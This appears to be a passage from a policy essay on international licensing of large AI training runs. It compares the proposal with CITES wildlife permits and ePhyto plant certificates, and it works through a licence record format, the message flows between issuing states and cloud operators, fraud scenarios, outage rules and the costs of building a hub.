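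The operator may not know what the chips are doing. Unlike an officer opening a crate, it cannot inspect the developer's code without exposing trade secrets. Heim and colleagues thought an operator could use information it mostly has already to tell training from ordinary use and estimate the size of a training run. Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic and want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips until better methods exist. They expect secure monitoring built into the chips to take another two to five years. They disagree partly because Heim and colleagues were mainly concerned with customers who might mislead an honest operator, while a treaty between rivals also has to catch an operator whose own government is helping to hide the run.

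The developer could also split the run between operators in several countries, each of which would see a job small enough to need no licence. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but researchers are improving it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives decentralized training as an example of research that a treaty might have to prohibit because it would undermine verification. The US rule counts the combined capacity of linked data centers, but this helps only if someone knows they are linked.

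The operator also has more at stake in the result than a customs officer, whose salary does not depend on whether the parrots get through. At US$3 per chip-hour, the Norwegian operator would earn about US$840 million from the Canadian run. Some developers own their data centers, so they would be checking themselves. BIS deals with this conflict of interest by threatening the operator's supply of chips. That threat is probably strong enough for now, because an operator without new American chips would soon struggle to compete. But only one government can make it, and it will weaken if other countries start to make equally good chips.

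A mistake is also harder to undo with an AI licence. Officials can seize parrots on arrival or even some weeks later, but once the developer has downloaded a finished model, it can make copies, and withdrawing the licence will not recover them.

### The case against licensing

Opponents of licensing worry more that the government will abuse its power to issue licences than that licences will be forged. The James Madison Institute argues that if the White House vets models before release, "an administration can extract concessions from frontier labs", because the labs would need only its approval to start earning revenue. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict what a model may tell its users, and the institute fears that the US government would come to resemble China's. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, has similar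 fears. In one of its examples, an administration gives one party early access to a powerful model before an election and secretly refuses it to the other.

The Center for American Progress still wants Congress to regulate models through public rules, with a limited power to restrict a model temporarily and a right to challenge the decision in court. These safeguards would answer much of the objection in a country with independent courts. They would help less where the courts do what the government wants, and an international system would have to accept licences from such countries too. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty could be misused for authoritarian ends, but argue that an uncontrolled race could leave the most powerful technology in the hands of perhaps one to ten people, which they consider a far greater danger. This argument assumes that superintelligence is a serious near-term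 possibility, which many opponents of licensing do not accept.

A related complaint is that licensing favours large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big developers had seen the unpublished US framework, while open-source developers were largely left out. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the government to publish it. Publication would remove that advantage, but the cost of applying would remain. How much that cost matters depends on the threshold. A licence for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more would affect only companies that can afford hundreds of millions of dollars of computing. The MIRI draft's threshold is low enough to apply to a university group with US$8,000 to spend.

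The Trump administration objects that heavy regulation stifles innovation, and its executive order credits American success partly to the removal of earlier rules. Reynolds made a more specific version of this argument for a smaller country. He told the BBC that a UK law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Developers might serve other markets first. This is a good reason for a medium-sized country not to act alone, but it also supports an international agreement, since a developer cannot avoid a rule that applies in every important market. Scher and colleagues make the same point about a halt, estimating that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

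Licensing by the size of a training run may also stop working after a few years. Scher and colleagues, who support such licensing, cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and the developer would no longer need permission under their draft. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but eventually they would be licensing runs on home computers. Scher and colleagues would prevent this by restricting research into better training methods, which they call controversial and "normally a bad idea". Without such restrictions, governments would have to accept that the licences will cover less each year.

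## What an AI licence hub would require

Suppose that, despite these objections, five states license training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more and agree to accept each other's licences. A cloud operator in one state would then have to ask another state's licensing authority whether a licence is genuine and how much of it remains unused. Most of the problems this raises have already come up in CITES and ePhyto, but officials do the checking in both systems, whereas here a company would do it.

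### Ten requirements

The middle column of this table draws on the two permit systems. The right-hand column is inference, because nobody has built an exchange for AI licences.

| Requirement | Evidence from the permit systems | What AI licences would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common licence record | ePhyto needed a shared format first | A shared way of counting FLOP |
| List of authorized issuers | CITES collects officials' signatures | A second list, of cloud operators |
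| Legal recognition | Paper-only laws delayed ePhyto | A duty on operators not to start without confirmation |
| Authenticated messages | The Hub checks each country's digital certificate | The issuer's signature on every reply |
| Notice of withdrawal | ePhyto sends a second message | Delivery within a day, while the run continues |
| Record of use | CITES wants systems to block reuse; the ePhyto Hub does not | A reservation before the run starts |
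| Limits on who sees commercial details | The IPPC restricts who may pass on certificate data | Protection from operators that compete with the developer |
| Outage rule | Traders fall back on paper | A time limit for runs already under way |
| Free software | GeNS brought in countries without their own systems | Software mainly for states that host data centers |
| Stable funding | Most countries did not pay for ePhyto in 2025 | A fee on each licence |

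### The licence record

One of Pogorelsky's lessons from ePhyto is that governments need to harmonize a certificate before they can exchange it electronically. The IPPC had almost finished that work when the Hub project began. Animal-health certificates still differ widely between countries, which he expected to hamper a global exchange. AI licences have an advantage because the five states could agree on one record before any of them designs its own.

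Much of it could follow the sample permit from CITES. For a licence from state A, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence number | A-2027-014 | Issuer, host state, operator |
| Issuing authority | State A's licensing office | Everyone, including the hub |
| Holder | The developer's legal name and company number | Issuer, host state, operator |
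| Permitted activity | Training one new model | Issuer, host state, operator |
| Limit | 10²⁷ FLOP, and 560 million H100-hours | Issuer, host state, operator |
| Period | 1 March to 31 August 2027 | Issuer, host state, operator |
| Permitted sites | Registered data centers in the five states | Issuer, host state, operator |
| Conditions | Operator holds the finished model until a final check | Issuer, host state, operator |
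| Status | Valid, suspended, withdrawn, expired or used up | Issuer, host state, operator |
| Amounts reserved and used | None at issue | Issuer (each operator knows its own share) |
| Technical file | Plans for data, code and safety tests | Issuer only |

The limit is the hardest field to define. State A might count only the computation that produced the final model, while the operator counts everything its chips did for the customer. If a fault then forced the developer to repeat a tenth of the work, the operator would record 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP and stop a lawful run. The states would have to decide whether repeated work counts and whether a low-precision operation counts as much as a high-precision one, and these decisions are probably more important than the design of the hub.

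A second limit in chip-hours would help because the operator already measures them for billing. An H100 running at half its maximum speed performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 560 million chip-hours. But if the developer improves its code and reaches 60% of the maximum speed, it can perform 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same number of chip-hours, and the bill won't show the extra 20%.

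### Issuers, laws and money

The operator has to know that "State A's licensing office" is entitled to issue licences. With five issuers, one web page could list each authority's network address and public key. It should also show whose licences each host state accepts, because State B might be sure that a licence came from State A and still consider A's safety rules too weak. Countries on the ePhyto Hub already make such choices separately for each partner.

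State A also needs a list of data center operators, because it shouldn't discuss licences with everyone who claims to be one. Each host state could register its own operators. The 2018 CITES paper offers a partial precedent, since it would let a Management Authority designate other bodies to exchange permit data. Its examples include the operator of a national single window, so a company seems to be eligible if its government vouches for it.

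ePhyto has had trouble with laws written for paper certificates. A state writing its first AI licensing law could avoid this by making the electronic record the only valid licence.

State B also needs a law that forbids operators from starting a large run until the issuer confirms the licence. The law should protect operators from their customers' claims if they stop a run because the issuer withdrew permission. Without that protection, an operator might reasonably decide that continuing the run is safer.

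Few poor states will license frontier training, but some may host it. Those that do would need free software to register operators, receive copies of requests and raise objections. The software should create and renew its own signing keys, since IPPC (2026) reports that digital signatures have been very hard to configure in GeNS.

Funding an AI hub should be easier than funding ePhyto has been. The IPPC wants US$1.263 million a year for ePhyto. If an AI hub needed the same amount and the five states issued 200 licences a year (a guess), a fee of about US$6,300 per licence would pay for it. With ten licences a year, the fee would be about US$126,000. Renting chips for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about US$1.7 billion at US$3 per chip-hour, so even the higher fee would hardly matter to the developer.

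### A company as the checker

Unlike a customs officer, a cloud operator checking a licence does not work for a government that has joined the treaty, and only its host state can readily punish it. It also has a large sale at stake. If it trains models of its own, a developer's licence would give it official confirmation of the size of a competitor's next model.

The plant-health system largely excludes this kind of checker, since only national agencies are supposed to transmit certificates. Companies do handle some of the data. PortCalls reports that the Philippines and Thailand have launched an exchange of ePhytos between traders, which it calls the first of its kind. But those traders are parties to the sale, and officials still decide whether to let the plants in.

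A closer precedent may be the outside bodies that NPPOs authorize to carry out plant-health work. The IPPC's *CPM-20 Report* (2026) describes plans for two guides, one on authorizing such bodies and one on audits. Work on the authorization guide will start only when there is a draft of the audit guide. That order makes sense for AI too, since a government that cannot audit a cloud operator has little reason to rely on the operator's checks.

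The operator in state B could put its question to state A directly or through its own government:

| | Direct query | Query through the host state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Seconds, if A's system is working | Seconds if B forwards it automatically, days if an official must approve |
| Secrecy | B may not learn of the run | B learns the developer, size and dates |
| A's power to block | Can refuse or not reply | Can refuse or not reply |
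| B's power to block | Can order its operator not to start | Can also delay the query without explanation |
| Proof that the operator is real | A needs B's list of operators | B vouches for the operator |

Developers book large clusters well in advance, which leaves some time to check a licence before a training run. But a cluster of 200,000 H100s costs US$600,000 an hour, so leaving it idle for 15 days, the time CITES allows for an ordinary reply about a permit, would cost US$216 million. The licence query therefore has to be automatic, or the operator has to make it weeks before the run.

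A developer that wants secrecy would prefer the direct route, because State B may have AI companies of its own and its officials might pass on what they learn. But B has a fair claim to know about a billion-dollar training run on its territory, and it can hardly enforce its law against operators without knowing which runs they host.

State B can stop any run in its territory whichever route the query takes. The indirect route also lets it do so quietly, because an official could delay a foreign developer's request while a domestic company booked the same chips. With a direct query, State A could similarly ignore operators in B to steer its developers towards data centers at home, but it could do that anyway by restricting the sites on the licence.

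A combination seems best. The operator sends its query straight to A, signed with a key that B has registered, and B automatically receives a copy. B then has two working days to object in a signed message that goes to both A and the operator. If B doesn't object, the run can start. This is nearly as fast as a direct query, and B can block a run only by objecting openly.

Some governments will refuse to let their companies report to a foreign authority. Those companies could send the same messages through the host state, which would have a deadline for forwarding them. This would be slower, but the licence record would not have to change.

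Operators could also misuse the system to look up licences that don't concern them. If anyone on the list could look up A-2027-014, a cloud company could then try A-2027-015 and learn about a rival's plans. The 2018 CITES paper lists a "token" for use with electronic permits but doesn't explain it. For AI licences, the token could be a secret code that the developer gives only to its chosen operator. State A would not answer a query without the code.

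### One licence, message by message

Suppose state A licenses a developer to carry out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and the developer rents 200,000 H100s from an operator in state B. At half the chips' maximum speed, the run performs 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and takes about 116 days.

| Step | From | To | Message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A's authority | Developer | Licence number and secret code |
| 2 | Developer | Operator in B | Licence, number and code |
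| 3 | Operator | A's authority | Request to reserve 10²⁷ FLOP, with the number, code, developer, dates and data center |
| 4 | A's authority | Operator | Signed confirmation of the reservation, with the conditions |
| 5 | B's authority | Operator and A's authority | Objection, if it has one, within two working days |
| 6 | Operator | A's authority | Daily status request and weekly report of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used |
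| 7 | A's authority | Operator | Signed and dated reply that the licence is still valid |
| 8 | Operator | A's authority | Notice that the run has ended, with the total used |
| 9 | A's authority | Operator | Permission to release the model, after which A closes the record |

The first two steps take place outside the hub. The hub carries the messages for the remaining steps and copies each one to B's authority. Like the ePhyto hub, it needs to read only the addresses on each message's envelope. The operator and the two authorities should encrypt the contents end to end so the hub's staff cannot read them. Because A signs its replies, nobody at the hub or in B's government can change a refusal into a confirmation without the operator noticing.

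Step 3 both checks the licence and reserves the computation. If these were separate messages, operators in B and C could both confirm that the licence was valid and then both start. A's system therefore has to process reservations one at a time and deduct each amount before it replies.

Singapore already does something like this for wildlife. According to CITES, its system records imports of listed specimens on a kind of stock card. When a trader applies to re-export some, the system checks the stock and passes on the application only if enough remain. State A would keep a similar account in FLOP.

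### Four attempts to cheat

The simplest fraud is to invent a licence. If the developer makes up the number A-2027-099, A will find no matching record when the operator sends it the number. If the developer copies a real number from another company's licence, it won't have the code and its name won't match the licence holder's. The developer could also set up a fake licensing office to answer the query, but the operator takes A's address and public key from the list of issuers and ignores any address on the licence.

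As with ePhyto, someone who stole an official's login could still create a false record that the hub would treat as real. But A issues so few licences that its staff could read all the new ones every week, which no agency issuing a million certificates a year could do.

Next, suppose the developer has a real licence but changes the limit on it from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁷. The operator asks to reserve 2 × 10²⁷, and A refuses because its record shows half that. The developer could instead reserve the correct amount and keep training past it. The operator would then have to stop the run at the limit, so the check depends on the operator's meter and honesty.

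In the third case, A withdraws the licence on day 60, when the run is a little over half finished. A sends the operator a signed notice, and the operator acknowledges it and stops the chips. If the notice does not arrive, the operator will learn of the withdrawal from the next daily status request, so the developer gains at most a day of training, or less than 1% of the run. The larger problem is the unfinished model, which may already be very capable. A condition of the licence could require all copies to stay in the data center, where the developer could test them remotely.

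An intruder in A's system could also send a false withdrawal, and each day this run is stopped costs US$14.4 million in idle chips. One safeguard would be to let one official suspend a licence for 24 hours but require a second official to make the withdrawal permanent.

Finally, the developer shows the same licence to an operator in state C. That operator asks A to reserve 10²⁷ FLOP, and A refuses because the operator in B has already reserved the full amount. This works even if the two requests arrive in the same second.

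The account also allows honest changes of plan. The developer could reserve 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in B and the remaining 4 × 10²⁶ in C. Or, if a fire closed the data center in B after 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the operator would report that amount and A would free the other 7 × 10²⁶ for use in C. A dishonest operator could help the developer exceed its limit by reporting 3 × 10²⁶ after running 9 × 10²⁶. To detect this, B's authority would have to compare the report with the operator's bills and electricity use.

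### When nobody answers

ePhyto traders can often fall back on a printout, but an AI licence with no paper version needs a rule for outages. A cautious one would be that no run starts without a fresh confirmation, while a run already under way may continue for 48 hours after the last one. In 48 hours the example run performs about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.7% of its limit. The 33-hour outage in January would not have stopped it.

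Some countries connected through the ePhyto Hub had trouble for several weeks, according to the IPPC, so 48 hours may not be enough. If it isn't, the operator should contact A's authority directly, using the address on the issuer list. A signs its replies, so an answer sent by e-mail is just as reliable. If that fails too, the operator saves the unfinished model and pauses the run, so the developer loses time and money but keeps its work.

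The finished model should never leave without a fresh confirmation, however long the outage lasts. Otherwise a developer that expected to lose its licence would have a strong motive to attack the hub in the last two days of a run.

Losing data in an outage could do more harm than the delay itself. The IPPC accepts losing up to one hour of data in a single outage, which is tolerable for plants because the exporting country can resend a certificate. But if A's database lost its record of the reservation for B, the licence would look unused and the operator in C could reserve it. After restoring its database, A should therefore ask every operator to resend its current reservations before it accepts new ones.

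Messages can go missing unnoticed even in normal operation. Under the IPPC's design rules, the Hub should lose no information, but the most common fault Pogorelsky heard about was that the system never sent certificates countries had issued during planned downtime. Somebody waiting for a plant certificate soon notices that it is missing, but nobody at the data center is expecting notice of a withdrawal. A's staff should therefore telephone the operator if it does not acknowledge a withdrawal within an hour.

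### Runs and lies that the hub would miss

If the developer shows no licence and the operator doesn't ask for one, no message is sent that anyone could refuse, as with the undeclared rhino horn in Vietnam. Finding an undeclared run requires other methods, such as tracking chips, inspecting data centers and making operators identify their customers.

The hub's records could still help a little. If B requires operators to report every large job, its officials can compare the reports with the reservations and ask about any job that has no reservation, such as one that keeps 200,000 chips busy for a month. This would catch careless operators more often than dishonest ones. B could also name the data centers that may host licensed runs, which would make a huge cluster anywhere else suspicious in itself. A draft CITES decision suggested something similar, designating particular ports for trade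 in listed species.

Splitting the run into smaller jobs would also avoid the licence requirement, and would be legal unless the law counts linked jobs together. Eleven jobs of about 9.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would each fall just below the licensing threshold.

The other gap is a real licence granted on false information. The developer could tell A that it will train a weather-forecasting model and instead train one to break into computer systems. Every message in the example would still be correct, as with the permits for the Nigerian gorillas.

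An operator might notice that a run does not seem to match its licence, so the hub should also carry reports from operators. The IPPC is studying a similar improvement to the notices that importing countries send when a shipment breaks their rules. But a cloud company will be slow to report a customer worth US$1.7 billion, so B would have to make reporting compulsory and check that operators do it. If A's own officials knew the application was false, the other states could do little except stop accepting A's licences.

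### Whether five states need a hub

One obvious objection is that a hub is more machinery than AI licences need. Five states could connect to each other with only ten direct links. At the IPPC's average of 300,000 certificates a month, the ePhyto Hub handles 200 certificates in about half an hour. Even if operators made a status request every day for each of 200 runs, the year's 23,200 requests would equal a little over two days of ePhyto traffic.

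The objection is also right on cost for five states. Ten links would cost US$500,000 at US$50,000 each, the estimate for plant certificates, compared with US$1.7 million for the ePhyto project.

They could try something simpler still, with A signing the licence and the operator checking the signature without contacting anyone:

| | Signed licence alone | Direct query | Query through a hub |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
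| Forged licence | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Altered limit | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Withdrawn licence | Missed without a separate notice | Caught | Caught |
| Same licence in state C | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Issuer's server fails | No effect | That state's new runs wait | That state's new runs wait |
| Hub fails | No hub | No hub | All new runs wait, unless operators can query directly |
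| Links for 5 issuing states | None | 10 | 5 |
| Links for 5 issuing states and 25 that only host | None | 135 | 30 |

Checking only a signature misses two of the four frauds. That check is useful at border posts without a reliable connection, but a data center with 200,000 chips is reliably online. Signatures are still useful on A's replies. The five states should therefore begin with direct queries and signed answers.

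The number of states that host data centers, much more than the number of licences, would eventually justify a hub. Each new host state needs a link to all five issuers. With five host-only states, the total reaches 35 links, which at US$50,000 each would cost about as much as the ePhyto project. Running the ePhyto Hub costs another US$180,000 a year, bringing the ten-year total to about US$3.5 million, or the cost of 70 links. That corresponds to 17 states, five that issue licences and 12 that only host.

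These figures are rough. Common rules would make each direct link cheaper, and an AI hub would need stronger security than one for plant certificates. Both points favour direct links, but officials from some richer countries told Pogorelsky that running the whole ePhyto system cost less than the administrative work of adding a few direct links to their own systems. A hub probably becomes worthwhile at between 10 and 20 states.

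States could need a hub sooner if they distrust each other. Suppose state A says it withdrew a licence on day 60, and the operator in state B denies receiving the notice. A neutral log of who sent what, and when, would help settle the dispute. Two rival powers might want such a log even if they were the only members, though they would first have to agree on who should run it.

An AI licence hub might be able to build on existing work. Australia and New Zealand have sent a test meat certificate through the ePhyto Hub, and UNICC told Pogorelsky it saw no technical barrier to adding animal-health certificates to GeNS. But the IPPC reports that a Latin American project on those certificates is developing its own approach. An AI hub would probably do so too, because the ePhyto Hub delivers documents but doesn't track how much of what they authorise remains unused. UNICC's experience of connecting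 100 countries would be more useful than its software.

If the states start without a hub, there is a serious risk that they will write a specification and then stop, as CITES did. To avoid this, they should fund a small office from the beginning to maintain the lists of issuers and operators, provide test software and help new members connect. If the messages work both over direct links and through a hub, as the 2018 CITES paper recommended for permits, the office can add a hub later without changing the licences.
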